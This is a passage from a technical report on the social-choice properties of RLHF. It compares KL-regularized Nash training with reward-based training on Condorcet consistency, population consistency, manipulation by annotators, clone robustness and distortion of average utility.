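log(π_τ(y)/π_ref(y)) = KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref) + [P(y ≻ π_τ) − 1/2]/τ

The KL divergence is never negative. If y is a Condorcet winner, it gets more than half the votes against any policy that sometimes gives another response, so the second term is positive. Nash training therefore makes a Condorcet winner more likely than it was under the reference, for any τ and any reference that gives the winner a probability strictly between zero and one.

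Reward-based training gives no such guarantee. With the same five voters, a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, it cuts the Condorcet winner's probability from 33% to 5%, while Nash training raises it to 64%. Three of the five voters rank this response first, so reward-based training also violates *majority consistency*, the weaker requirement that the first choice of more than half the voters should win. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, by Xiao and colleagues, cites such failures in claiming that reward modeling satisfies almost none of the foundational axioms. That claim is too strong in the tabular setting, where reward modeling satisfies anonymity, population consistency, and unanimity for boosts.

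The same equation shows how close Nash training comes to Condorcet's criterion. Suppose a gets at least 1/2 + δ of the votes against every other response. The log of its boost is then at least δ(1 − π_τ(a))/τ, and it can't exceed log(1/π_ref(a)), since π_τ(a) is at most one. Rearranging gives

π_τ(a) ≥ 1 − (τ/δ) · log(1/π_ref(a))

For example, if *a* wins 60% of the votes against every rival and the reference gives it a probability of 1%, then τ = 0.001 guarantees it a probability of at least 95%. If *a*'s reference log-probability is −100, as is common for a paragraph of text, the inequality guarantees nothing until τ falls below 0.001. So the rule meets the criterion in the limit as τ approaches 0, but the less likely the majority's preferred wording is under the reference, the smaller τ must be.

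### When two groups agree

Population consistency survives the penalty exactly. Suppose two groups have preference probabilities P₁ and P₂, and that Nash training on either group alone gives the same policy π, with the same reference and τ. Then for each response y,

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = P₁(y ≻ π)/τ + c₁

log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = P₂(y ≻ π)/τ + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. If the first group makes up a share λ of the merged population, its preference probabilities are P = λP₁ + (1 − λ)P₂. Multiplying the first equation by λ and the second by 1 − λ and adding them gives

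log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = P(y ≻ π)/τ + constant

So π solves the equilibrium equation for the merged population, and that equation has only one solution.

Reward-based training also passes, provided both groups judge responses from the same D and the fitted rewards are finite. If the two groups yield the same policy, they have the same rewards up to a constant. Those rewards predict the same win rates, so each response has the same Borda score in both groups. The merged population also has these scores, so it has the same rewards and policy.

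The penalty therefore removes the maximal lottery's Condorcet consistency but preserves its population consistency. Brandl and Brandt (2026) note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that, for rules without lotteries, the two properties already conflict in electorates of at most nine voters with three options. The regularized equilibrium also meets the mild conditions of the theorem that singles out the maximal lottery. Since it is a different rule, it must violate the theorem's other requirement, composition consistency.

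However, the guarantee holds only if the groups' policies match exactly. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. In the first, a third of the people have the ranking abc, a third bca and a third cab. In the second, a third have each of the reversed rankings, cba, acb and bac. The reference gives a, b and c probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, and τ = 0.01.

| Trained on | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
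| First group | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| Second group | 29% | 34% | 37% |
| Both groups together | 10% | 80% | 10% |

Each group has a majority cycle, so as τ falls, the policy trained on either group alone approaches a probability of one third for each response. The two cycles run in opposite directions and cancel when the groups merge. Every pair of responses is then tied, and training returns the reference policy for every τ. Developers could therefore find that two countries' annotators separately produce nearly the same model, yet get a very different one from the combined data.

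*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives a related warning that a KL penalty can break ties under Borda's method only by keeping the model close to a pretrained one, which may not be aligned.

### One person, one ballot

Both kinds of training are anonymous among people in the tabular setting, since P depends on how many people prefer a to b, not on who they are. Real datasets can unintentionally break this anonymity. If one annotator labels ten times as many pairs as another, and the loss weights every comparison equally, that annotator has ten times the influence.

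Anonymity doesn't extend to the reference. Swapping a person's ballot with the reference's would change the result, because the two ballots have different weights. If the reference counts as a voter, the rule is therefore weighted voting.

### How far one ballot can move the policy

Without a penalty, a single ballot can flip the maximal lottery from one response to another when the vote is nearly tied. The penalty prevents this in Nash training. Let p be the equilibrium for n people with preference probabilities P. One person then submits a different ballot, which changes the probabilities to P′ and the equilibrium to q. Subtracting the logarithms of the two equilibrium equations gives

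log(p(y)/q(y)) = [P(y ≻ p) − P′(y ≻ q)]/τ + constant

As in the uniqueness proof, multiply by p(y) − q(y) and sum over the responses. The left side becomes KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p). On the right, write P′(y ≻ q) as P(y ≻ q) plus the change that the new ballot causes. The terms with P alone cancel, as they did in that proof, because of the game's *skew symmetry*: one player's gain in votes is the other's loss. What remains is

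KL(p ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_y [q(y) − p(y)] · [P′(y ≻ q) − P(y ≻ q)]/τ

One ballot among n changes each preference probability by at most 1/n. If d = Σ_y |p(y) − q(y)| is the total absolute change in the policy, the right side is therefore at most d/(nτ). Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, makes each KL divergence at least d²/2, so the left side is at least d². Together these give d² ≤ d/(nτ), and hence

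d ≤ 1/(nτ)

With 1,000 people and τ = 0.1, changing one ballot changes the response probabilities by at most 0.01 in total. Some responses gain whatever probability others lose, so at most half a percentage point moves between responses. If a person's utility ranges from 0 to 1, changing their ballot can raise their expected utility by at most 0.005. The bound is reasonably tight, since when two responses are nearly tied, one switched vote causes about half the change it allows.

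Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for any strongly convex penalty, including KL, in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*. They use it to control the effect of estimation errors in P, which works because the argument does not depend on why the votes changed. The identity version of reward-based training satisfies the same 1/(nτ) bound, so this kind of stability doesn't require a game.

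Fitting Bradley-Terry rewards does not give the same protection. Suppose a and b are the only responses, and 999 of 1,000 people prefer a. At τ = 0.1, their votes add 69 to a's log-odds. If the reference favors b by 80 in log-odds, the policy almost always gives b. If the one dissenter changes sides, a's reward becomes infinite and the policy always gives a. Limits on the size of the rewards prevent this in practice, but the KL penalty alone does not.

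For Nash training, k people acting together can cause a total change of at most k/(nτ). This total cannot exceed 2, so at τ = 0.1 the bound is uninformative for groups larger than a fifth of the population. Kim and colleagues propose an axiom, *population-bounded manipulability*, under which a group can make its favorite response certain only if it is the whole population. They prove that pure Borda and the maximal lottery violate it. Nash training with a penalty satisfies it, but almost trivially, because no response becomes certain if the reference can produce others.

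In these formulas, n is the number of ballots that training averages for a given prompt, which may be far smaller than the total number of annotators. If three people judge a prompt and the model learns nothing from similar prompts, the bound at τ = 0.1 exceeds 2 and so guarantees nothing.

### When a dishonest ballot pays

Limiting each person's influence reduces the gain from lying but doesn't remove it. In the five-voter example, three people rank a first, b second and c third. Suppose one of them falsely ranks c above b. The share of people who rank b above c drops from 100% to 80%, which lowers b's Borda score until it equals a's. With uniform D, a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, reward-based training gives option a only 5% when everyone votes honestly. After the lie, a and b get about 50% each. Voting theorists call this tactic *burying*, and Borda's method is known to be vulnerable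 to it.

Under Nash training with the same settings, the lie backfires. The liar's favorite, a, falls from 64% to 61%, and the liar's least favorite, c, rises from 5% to 9%. Response c was not a strong rival to a, so making c look better mostly makes c more common.

Voters can still manipulate Nash training with other lies. In the 23-voter cycle, majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Four of the voters rank z first, x second and y last. Suppose one of these four falsely ranks x above z. The next table shows the effect with a uniform reference.

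| τ | Ballot | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | honest | 21% | 65% | 14% |
| 0.01 | false | 26% | 58% | 15% |
| 0.1 | honest | 22% | 42% | 37% |
| 0.1 | false | 25% | 40% | 34% |

At τ = 0.01, voting against z makes z more likely. The false ballot raises x's probability, which lowers y's because x beats y, and z gains because y beats z. Since y is the voter's last choice and both other responses gain, the voter benefits from lying however strongly they feel about each response. This effect also violates *monotonicity*, the axiom that moving a response up in someone's ranking should never make it less likely. Kim and colleagues list this violation as a known failure of maximal lotteries.

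At τ = 0.1, demoting z again has the usual effect of making z less likely. The lie now benefits the voter only if their value for x is at least 57% of the way from their value for y to their value for z. A larger penalty thus leaves fewer people with a reason to tell this particular lie.

### What exact honesty would cost

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that, with at least three options, a rule without randomness makes honesty always optimal only if it is a dictatorship or rules out some options in advance. Gibbard's 1977 theorem on randomized rules, which Lederer recounts, implies that only one such rule is anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof. This is the *uniform random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random and adopts their favorite option. Here strategyproof means that no one can raise their expected utility by lying, whatever utilities underlie their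 ranking.

For a language model, random dictatorship would mean giving each response as often as people rank it first. With two responses and a neutral reference, reward-based training at τ = 1 does this. With more responses, no method that learns only from pairwise comparisons can do it, as Kim and colleagues point out. Suppose half the population has the ranking abc and the other half cba. Every pair is then tied, just as it would be if all six rankings were equally common. Pairwise comparisons therefore can't distinguish these two populations, even though a is the first choice of half the people in the first and only a third in the second.

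Lederer also shows that a weaker honesty requirement is still hard to reconcile with Condorcet's criterion. With four or more options, no Condorcet-consistent rule gives everyone a reason to be honest, even if each possible ranking comes with just one utility function (subject to a mild symmetry condition). Honesty is easier to secure among people who value their favorite far above everything else. These are also the people whom the false ballot at τ = 0.1 fails to help.

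These theorems concern exact properties, but in a large electorate the regularized equilibrium can come close to satisfying Condorcet's criterion while leaving each person little to gain by lying. A smaller τ brings it closer to the criterion but loosens the bound on that gain. Adding people tightens the bound without affecting how close the equilibrium is to the criterion. For example, with a million people, τ = 0.001, and a Condorcet winner that has 60% majorities and a reference probability of 1%, Nash training gives that response a probability of at least 95%, and no individual can gain more than 0.0005 in expected utility by lying.

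### Strategic annotators

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues show that existing RLHF algorithms, including recent ones designed to serve diverse groups, are not strategyproof, and that a single strategic labeler can cause arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare. They also prove that with k labelers, any strategyproof algorithm must perform k times worse than the best policy in the worst case.

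This is compatible with the 1/(nτ) bound, which limits how far probabilities move, not how much harm the movement does. Raising the probability of a very dangerous answer by half a percentage point could matter a great deal. The bound also assumes that each person has an equal and limited ballot on every pair. A reward model that generalizes from a few labels does not ensure this.

According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), labelers who choose probabilistically can manipulate training by misstating how consistently they prefer one response, as well as which one they prefer. As η grows and choices become deterministic, they can misstate only which one they prefer, and RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that decides issue by issue. The theorem measures the outcome by adding up votes across comparisons, which in the tabular setting amounts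 to the Borda scores. People who care about the final policy can still gain by lying, because the policy depends nonlinearly on the differences between those scores. The burying example is therefore consistent with the theorem, even though all five voters in it choose deterministically.

Dai and Fleisig considered strategyproofness less pressing for RLHF than for elections, because RLHF has so many possible responses and outputs a set of scores instead of one winner. An annotator who sees a handful of random pairs would struggle to work out how to gain by lying. Manipulation is easier for a coordinated group that wants the model to favor a particular product or party, because its members only need to vote the same way whenever the subject comes up.

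### Changing the reference instead

No bound of this kind protects against someone who can set the reference. If that person multiplies one response's reference probability by e^s and rescales the rest, the argument used for ballots gives a total change of at most s/2, which does not depend on n or τ. Doubling a response's reference odds can therefore shift up to 17 percentage points of probability. A shift of about this size occurs when there are two responses whose votes and reference odds nearly balance, and it can raise one response from 41% to 59%.

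At τ = 0.1, at least 35 people in an electorate of 1,000 would have to change their ballots to cause the same shift, or about 35,000 in an electorate of a million. Recruiting more annotators makes each of them less able to manipulate the result but does not change the developer's power over the reference.

### Does regularization improve the rule?

With the penalty, the maximal lottery is no longer exactly Condorcet consistent and loses the strict Pareto property, but its result changes smoothly with the votes. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, by Ezgi Korkmaz, claims in its abstract that regularization improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, while Borda count still fails key axioms when regularized. Korkmaz takes this as a principled reason to prefer Nash-style training to the standard RLHF objective.

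Ma and colleagues cite the work under another title, *The Axiomatic Value of Regularization in AI Alignment from Human Preferences*. The author, conference, subject and results match, so this is almost certainly the same paper. Ma and colleagues credit Korkmaz with proving that the KL-regularized equilibrium satisfies population consistency, approximate strategyproofness and a regularized form of Pareto optimality, and with a result about irrelevant alternatives. They caution that these guarantees do not generally hold for every strongly convex penalty.

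Neither the abstract nor this summary defines the regularized Pareto property or approximate strategyproofness. The comparison of boosts and the 1/(nτ) bound are natural candidates for these definitions, but Korkmaz's may differ. The abstract also doesn't specify which axioms regularized Borda fails, though it can't fail population consistency in the form proved above.

The case for Nash training therefore depends on which axioms are counted. Population consistency and unanimity for boosts don't distinguish Nash training from reward-based training, and approximate strategyproofness doesn't distinguish it from the identity version of reward-based training. Among the axioms about voters, the clearest difference is that Nash training always makes a Condorcet winner more likely, while reward-based training can make it much less likely.

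The table compares the rules in the tabular setting, assuming that people have consistent rankings, that D covers all responses and that the reference can produce them all.

| Property | Borda, no penalty | Reward-based, with penalty | Maximal lottery, no penalty | Nash, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity among people | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| If all prefer a to b, a is at least as likely | yes | no | yes | no |
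| If all prefer a to b, a gets the larger boost | no reference | yes | no reference | yes |
| Everyone's first choice gets probability one | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A Condorcet winner gets probability one | no | no | yes | only as τ approaches zero |
| A Condorcet winner gains on the reference | no reference | no | no reference | yes |
| Population consistency | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Honesty is always optimal | no | no | no | no |
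| Largest total change from one of n ballots | 2 | up to 2 with fitted rewards, 1/(nτ) in the identity version | 2 | 1/(nτ) |

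## Does the list of responses change the result?

Election organizers decide who is on the ballot, and a good voting rule limits how much that decision affects the result. A language model's ballot contains every possible string, but a similar decision can still affect the result, because the reference policy and the comparison distribution determine how much each string counts.

### Treating options alike

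Both kinds of training violate neutrality, the equal treatment of all options, by design. If every pair of responses is tied, a neutral rule must give all responses the same probability, but regularized training returns the reference, which does so only if it is uniform.

A weaker property does hold. If we swap a and b in the ballots, the reference and D together, they also swap in the result, so any advantage one has over the other comes from those inputs.

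The boosts are neutral up to a common factor in reward-based training if D is uniform, but not in Nash training, because there the reference affects how often each opponent appears. In the earlier cycle where everyone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, the votes treat the three responses symmetrically, but with the reference (0.346, 0.604, 0.050) at τ = 0.1, the boosts are 1.4 for a, 0.4 for b and 5 for c.

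It is also unclear what the reference should be uniform over. If there are three ways to write "don't lend it" and one way to write "lend it", a reference that is uniform over wordings favors not lending by 3 to 1, so it can't also be uniform over recommendations.

### Three meanings of independence

Authors use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for several different conditions.

Arrow's version fixes the list of responses and varies the votes. It requires that how the rule ranks a against b depend only on how people rank a against b. Nash training violates this even if we rank responses by their boosts. With the five voters, a uniform reference and τ = 1, b gets a slightly larger boost than a. Now suppose the two voters who rank b first, c second and a last move a above c. No voter has changed how they rank a against b, but everyone now prefers both to c, and a gets the larger boost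 at every τ.

The psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 version varies the list, requiring the odds of a against b to stay the same whatever else is available. If only a and b exist and the reference is uniform, the odds under Nash training are e^{0.1/τ}. At τ = 0.3/log 2, or about 0.433, this is the cube root of 2, about 1.26. Adding the clumsy response c, again with a uniform reference, lowers the odds to 1.

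The result of reward-based training changes more. At the same τ, with uniform D, adding c moves the odds of a against b from 2.6 to about 0.5, because adding c to the comparisons changes the fitted rewards. The formula π_ref(y) · e^{r(y)/τ} gives odds that depend only on a and b only while the rewards are fixed.

Luce's condition also appears in this literature as an assumption about annotators. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that RLHF algorithms can reward responses that people don't prefer, because their choice models assume this condition, and that this hinders new query formats. Suppose people are evenly split between two answers, and annotators choose the best of three responses, two of which are wordings of the same answer. The answer with one wording gets half the choices, and each wording of the other answer gets a quarter. A model with Luce's property, fitted to these choices, predicts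 that people would prefer the first answer two to one over either wording of the second, although they are evenly split. Pairwise queries avoid this particular error.

A third version requires only that removing options the rule never selects does not change the result. The maximal lottery satisfies it, because a lottery that no rival beats is still unbeaten when there are fewer rivals. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tested this by repeating its color experiment without the third color. The maximal-lottery model's answer stayed the same, but the RLHF model switched to the majority's favorite.

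The paper's conclusion that maximal-lottery methods satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives is too broad. In the 23-voter cycle, the lottery gives z a probability of only 1/11, but removing z raises x's probability from 3/11 to 1 and lowers y's from 7/11 to 0.

With a positive τ, every response that the reference can produce keeps some probability, so the third version says almost nothing about Nash training. An approximate form does hold. Suppose a developer deletes c, which had probability ε, and rescales the reference over the remaining responses. Let p be the old equilibrium, rescaled in the same way, and q the new one. Subtracting the logarithms of their equations gives

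log(p(y)/q(y)) = [P(y ≻ p) − P(y ≻ q)]/τ + (ε/τ) · [P(y ≻ c) − P(y ≻ p)] + constant

As with the effect of a single ballot, multiply by p(y) − q(y) and sum. The first bracket contributes zero, and the second contributes at most ε/τ times d, the total absolute difference between p and q. The left side is at least d², so

d ≤ ε/τ

The same argument works for deleting a set of responses with total probability ε. At τ = 0.1, deleting responses that make up 0.1% of the policy's output changes the rest by at most 0.01 in total. This partly justifies analyzing a short list of serious answers and ignoring gibberish. In the 23-voter cycle, though, z is far too likely for the bound to help.

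*Regularity*, a condition for randomized rules, requires that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Distortion in Online Voting*, apply it to elections in which candidates arrive one at a time and a rejected candidate can't return. They show that random dictatorship is regular, and that any regular rule that doesn't depend on the order of arrival can run in this setting with the same outcome probabilities as when all candidates are available at once.

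Adding a response to the list can change the result under both Nash training and reward-based training. At τ = 0.1 with uniform references, adding c raises the probability of b from 27% to 31% under Nash training and from 2% to 95% under reward-based training. Marketing researchers call this a decoy effect, since an inferior version of a product makes the product look better.

### Which version does Korkmaz prove?

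Ma and colleagues credit Ezgi Korkmaz with showing that the KL-regularized equilibrium satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. Neither their summary nor the abstract of *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* specifies which version of independence. The examples above show that the equilibrium as a whole satisfies neither Arrow's version nor Luce's, so the result must concern something weaker or differently defined.

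One candidate is a property of the best reply. Against a fixed opponent π′, the best reply satisfies

π(a)/π(b) = (π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) · e^{[P(a ≻ π′) − P(b ≻ π′)]/τ}

A third response appears only through the opponent, π′, so Luce's condition holds as long as π′ stays the same. It would fail with a squared-distance penalty, which fits Ma and colleagues' warning that Korkmaz's guarantees don't extend to every strongly convex penalty. This is only a guess at what the theorem says. If the guess is right, the property is much less useful than its name suggests, because in training the opponent changes whenever the list of responses does.

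### Exact duplicates

Suppose c is an exact duplicate of b, so people are evenly split between the two and both do equally well against every other response. As with wordings that get the same votes, we can sum the equilibrium equation over b and c and treat the pair as one response with their combined reference probability. If the copies share the reference probability that b had alone, the equation doesn't change, and since it has only one solution, every other response keeps its probability. If each copy has as much reference weight as the original, k copies multiply the group's reference odds by k. At τ = 0.1, a 60% majority for a multiplies a's odds by e, about 2.7, so three copies of b are enough to outweigh it.

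A uniform reference over the list gives a response extra weight each time it is copied. A rule with a KL penalty therefore cannot satisfy both neutrality, which requires a uniform reference, and clone invariance, which requires duplicates to share the reference weight of a single response. The maximal lottery satisfies both properties.

Reward-based training also needs the same condition on D. Borda scores don't change if copies divide the original's share of D, but if copies add to that share, they change the mix of opponents each response is compared with. For example, b's reward exceeds a's only when the clumsy response c makes up more than a fifth of D. Listing b four times in a uniform D lowers c's share from a third to a sixth, so b's reward falls below a's. When D and π_ref are the same distribution, the two conditions are the same.

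Real rewordings are rarely exact duplicates. The axiom also covers clones that people don't like equally, such as b and c, which every voter in the five-voter electorate ranks next to each other. The table gives the final probability of a at τ = 0.1 under different assumptions about c. D and the reference are identical in every row, and a and b start with equal shares.

| Response c | a under Nash training | a under reward-based training |
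|---|---|---|
| absent | 73% | 98% |
| exact duplicate, takes half of b's share | 73% | 98% |
| exact duplicate, brings an equal share of its own | 58% | 97% |
| clumsier wording, takes half of b's share | 76% | 41% |
| clumsier wording, brings an equal share of its own | 64% | 5% |

Sharing protects reward-based training only against exact duplicates. Once people agree that b is better than c, b's wins over c raise its Borda score, and b can overtake a without winning any new support against a. In Nash training, each vote b wins from c is also a loss for c, so these votes cancel within the group, leaving only the small change from 73% to 76%.

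### Near-duplicates

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, replace exact clones with approximate ones. They represent each response by a vector of numbers, as language models do, and assume that each person's reward changes smoothly with distance between vectors. A method is *robust to approximate clones* if adding a response close enough to an existing one gives the two nearly equal rewards and barely changes any other reward.

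They proved that the standard Bradley-Terry fit fails this test because adding a near-copy of a response changes the average win rates that the fit matches. It fails even when P is known exactly and the fit includes a small penalty on large rewards.

Their remedy is to weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other response on the list. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two weights. They illustrate this with responses at three corners of a square, which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A fourth response placed very close to one of the outer two takes most of its weight, leaving it with 0.025 while the new response has 0.395. The other two change only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. In this report's notation, the weights replace D. The result is still Borda's method, but the opponents are spread over the space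 of responses, whatever the model generated.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the standard and weighted losses on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, answers about romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but answers about art had the highest after extra near-copies were added. With the weighted loss, the averages hardly changed. Procaccia and colleagues say that this one prompt doesn't show how common the problem is in practice, and that real answers may not fall into such distinct categories.

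Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies are often easy to find and merge before training, so near-copies are the harder case. They also point out that the weighted loss still depends on someone's choice of vectors, distance and response space. That choice is hard because "lend it" and "don't lend it" differ by one word and might have nearby vectors.

The guarantee also covers only the rewards, not the policy. If new wordings add reference probability, the policy shifts towards them even when no reward has changed. A small τ also magnifies any reward changes that remain. At τ = 0.01, raising one response's reward by 0.05 relative to another's multiplies the odds of choosing it over the other by about 148.

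Maximal lotteries handle exact clones, but Halpern and colleagues report that they don't handle approximate ones, however close the approximation. Suppose that a′ is a rewording of a that does equally well against every other response, and that 50.1% of people prefer a′ to a. Any lottery that puts probability on a could then do better by moving it to a′, so a′ gets all of a's probability, as it would even if only 50.0001% preferred it. This usually has little effect on other responses, because if there was only one maximal lottery before a′ was added, the combined probability of a and a′ stays near a's original probability when the two are close enough. But if a was exactly tied with b, a rewording that beats both by a tiny margin gets all the probability.

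The KL penalty removes these jumps. By the argument that limited the effect of one ballot, if no preference probability changes by more than ε, the equilibrium changes by at most ε/τ in total. So if a near-copy splits the original's reference probability with it, and its preference probabilities are within ε of an exact copy's, the result is within ε/τ of the exact-copy result. If a and a′ are the only responses, their reference probabilities are equal and τ = 0.1, the 50.1% majority gives a′ only 50.25% of the answers. Regularization clearly improves the rule here, provided that near-copies split the reference probability.

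### The theorem behind the maximal lottery

Two axioms together single out the maximal lottery, and Brandl and colleagues motivate both as protection against a central planner. Population consistency guards against a planner who strategically divides the electorate, and composition consistency guards against one who adds variants of an option.

The regularized equilibrium satisfies population consistency, so it must violate composition consistency if the theorem's other assumptions hold. Brandl and Brandt restate these assumptions in their 2026 revision, which covers electorates with a finite number of voters. The theorem requires a result for every finite list of options, so we define the reference for each list by taking one fixed set of weights and rescaling those of the listed options to sum to one.

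| Assumption | What it requires | Nash training with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | Copying the whole electorate changes nothing. | holds, since P stays the same |
| Faithfulness | With one voter and two options, the worse one doesn't get probability one. | holds |
| Continuity | A very large group's result isn't overturned by a fixed small group. | holds |
| Resolvability | One extra voter can always break a tie between lotteries. | holds, since there is only one equilibrium |
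| Convexity | If two lotteries are acceptable, so is any mixture of them. | holds for the same reason |
| Infinite universe | There is no limit on how many options could exist. | holds if responses can have any length |

The original version fits less well. It allows only rational probabilities, but the exponentials here usually give irrational ones. With two options and a single voter, it also requires the voter's preferred option to get probability one, whereas Nash training with τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference gives that option 99.3%. Brandl and colleagues had already noted that a weaker condition would be enough. The revision adopts one and also allows real-valued probabilities.

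The theorem doesn't assume neutrality, so it can still apply to a rule that has a reference. The regularized rule satisfies all the background conditions but violates composition consistency.

(With a maximum response length, the universe is finite. Brandl and Brandt show that for any finite universe of at least five options, other rules can satisfy both axioms. The calculation below shows directly that the regularized rule isn't one of them.)

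Random dictatorship also satisfies population consistency and violates composition consistency. But Brandl and colleagues note that it satisfies clone invariance, because a voter whose favorite is one of the clones supports the group however many clones there are. Nash training violates even clone invariance, as the change from 73% to 76% showed.

### What happens inside a group of wordings

Let B be a group of clones, such as all the ways to say "lend only what you can afford to lose". Write π(B) for the group's total probability, and π_B and ρ_B for the policy's and the reference's probabilities within the group, each rescaled to add up to one. Every wording in B gets the same share s of its votes from outside the group, so for y in B

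P(y ≻ π) = s + π(B) · P(y ≻ π_B)

Substituting this into the equilibrium equation and dropping everything common to the group gives

π_B(y) ∝ ρ_B(y) · e^{π(B) · P(y ≻ π_B)/τ}

This is regularized Nash training on the group alone, but with τ/π(B) in place of τ. The penalty inside a group that supplies a quarter of the answers is therefore four times as large. With a reference that is neutral between b and c and τ = 0.1, b would get 99.3% of the probability if b and c were the only responses. In the row of the earlier table where c takes half of b's share, b gets only 77% of the group's probability. Clones therefore don't divide their total as composition consistency requires.

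To find the total, let W be the sum of ρ_B(y) · e^{π(B) · P(y ≻ π_B)/τ} over the group. Taking the logarithm of π_B(y)/ρ_B(y) and averaging over π_B gives

KL(π_B ‖ ρ_B) = π(B)/(2τ) − log W

because a policy wins half the votes against itself. Summing the equilibrium equation over B and substituting for W then gives

π(B) ∝ π_ref(B) · e^{P(B ≻ π)/τ} · e^{−KL(π_B ‖ ρ_B)}

Here P(B ≻ π) is the vote share that B would get as a single response, counting one half against itself. A single response with the group's combined reference probability would have only the first two factors. The last factor measures how much probability the group loses by having several wordings. It equals 1, meaning no loss, only if training leaves the reference's mix of wordings unchanged, as it does with exact duplicates. The further people's preferences about wording pull the policy away from that mix, the more probability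 the group loses to other answers. To make up the loss, the group needs an extra τ · KL(π_B ‖ ρ_B) of the vote.

The next table applies this to the five voters at τ = 0.1. The reference assigns probability 1/2 to a and 1/2 to b and c combined, and only the split between b and c varies.

| Reference split, b to c | e^{−KL} | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b only | 1 | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| 90 to 10 | 0.96 | 74% | 25% | 1% |
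| 50 to 50 | 0.86 | 76% | 18% | 6% |
| 10 to 90 | 0.89 | 75% | 7% | 18% |
| 1 to 99 | 0.98 | 74% | 1% | 26% |

The group's total changes by only a few points despite a complete change in its wording. In the last row, the group loses little because training mostly keeps the reference's wording, even though all five voters consider it worse.

The loss can be much larger when there are many wordings and the main vote is close. Suppose people are evenly split between a, which has one wording, and a group of 100 equally likely wordings. Everyone has the same favorite wording within the group, and the reference gives a and the group probability one half each. As τ approaches zero, the policy approaches the maximal lottery closest to the reference, which uses only a and the favorite wording. The reference favors a over that wording by 100 to 1, so the group ends up with about 1% of the answers,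 although half the population prefers its recommendation.

A clear majority would prevent this, because the votes' effect grows as 1/τ while the loss factor can't fall below the favorite wording's share of the group's reference probability. At a fixed τ, however, how much rewording affects the result depends on how the reference spreads its probability over wordings. Even if people agree equally with two answers, one that needs rephrasing loses some of its weight, while one that the reference already phrases as people like keeps all of it.

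## How much average utility is lost?

A rule can satisfy many axioms and still choose answers that few people value much, because the axioms so far concern how people vote rather than how much they benefit from the result. *Distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a rule delivers. A rule with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average utility, and a rule with a distortion of 3 can deliver as little as a third of it.

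The voting definition of distortion does not carry over directly to RLHF, so Dai and Fleisig suggested adapting the idea behind it, which is robustness to information the votes leave out. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang then gave a definition and the first bounds in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

### Utilities, noisy choices and a budget

In their model, each person assigns each response y a utility u(y) between 0 and 1. Write U(y) for its average over people, and U(π) for the average over the responses that a policy gives. People choose noisily, each according to a Bradley-Terry model of their own:

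P(y ≻ z) = average over people of σ(η · (u(y) − u(z)))

The *sharpness* η determines how reliably people pick the option they value more. At η = 5, someone who values y at 1 and z at 0 picks y 99.3% of the time, while someone who values y only 0.2 more than z picks it 73% of the time.

Noise in people's choices is useful because it reveals something about how strong their preferences are. In the five-voter electorate, three people prefer a to b and two prefer b to a. Suppose the three value a at 0.01 and b at 0.005, while the two value b at 1 and a at 0. Then b's average utility is 67 times a's. If everyone always picks their preferred response, a still wins 60% of the comparisons, and the votes don't show that b has the higher average utility. At η = 5, the three who barely care choose almost at random, and b wins 69%.

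According to Gölz and colleagues, classical results show that without such noise, Borda's method and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion, and the distortion of even the best randomized rules grows with the number of options.

The policy must also stay within a *KL budget* K, meaning that KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ K. If π* is the policy with the highest average utility within the budget, distortion is the largest value that

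U(π*) / U(π)

can take for any population, reference and budget, given unlimited comparisons.

### A tie that hides a difference

Noisy comparisons still don't reveal average utility exactly. Suppose η = 5 and 19.9% of people value a at 1 and b at 0, while the rest value b at 0.1 and a at 0. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves their choices only about four times as far from an even split, because the logistic curve flattens out. The two groups' effects cancel, so each response wins about half the comparisons, even though a's average utility is 0.199 and b's is 0.080.

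Now add 98 more responses that everyone values exactly as they value b. Every pair is tied, so the comparisons would look the same whichever of the 100 responses was the valuable one. Any rule must give some response a probability of at most 1%. If that happens to be the valuable one, the policy's average utility is 0.081 when it could have been 0.199, a ratio of 2.4. As the number of responses grows and the majority's preference gets weaker, the ratio approaches

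C(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^−η) / (1 − e^−η)

which is about 2.5 at η = 5. Gölz and colleagues conclude that no rule can guarantee a distortion below C(η) when each person contributes one comparison.

Average utility is lost because the probability of choosing y over z is not linear in the difference in utility. If it were, P(y ≻ z) − 1/2 would be proportional to U(y) − U(z), and the votes would identify the response with the highest average utility. Halpern and colleagues point out that with any nonlinear curve, two populations can produce identical votes and differ in average utility, even with only two responses.

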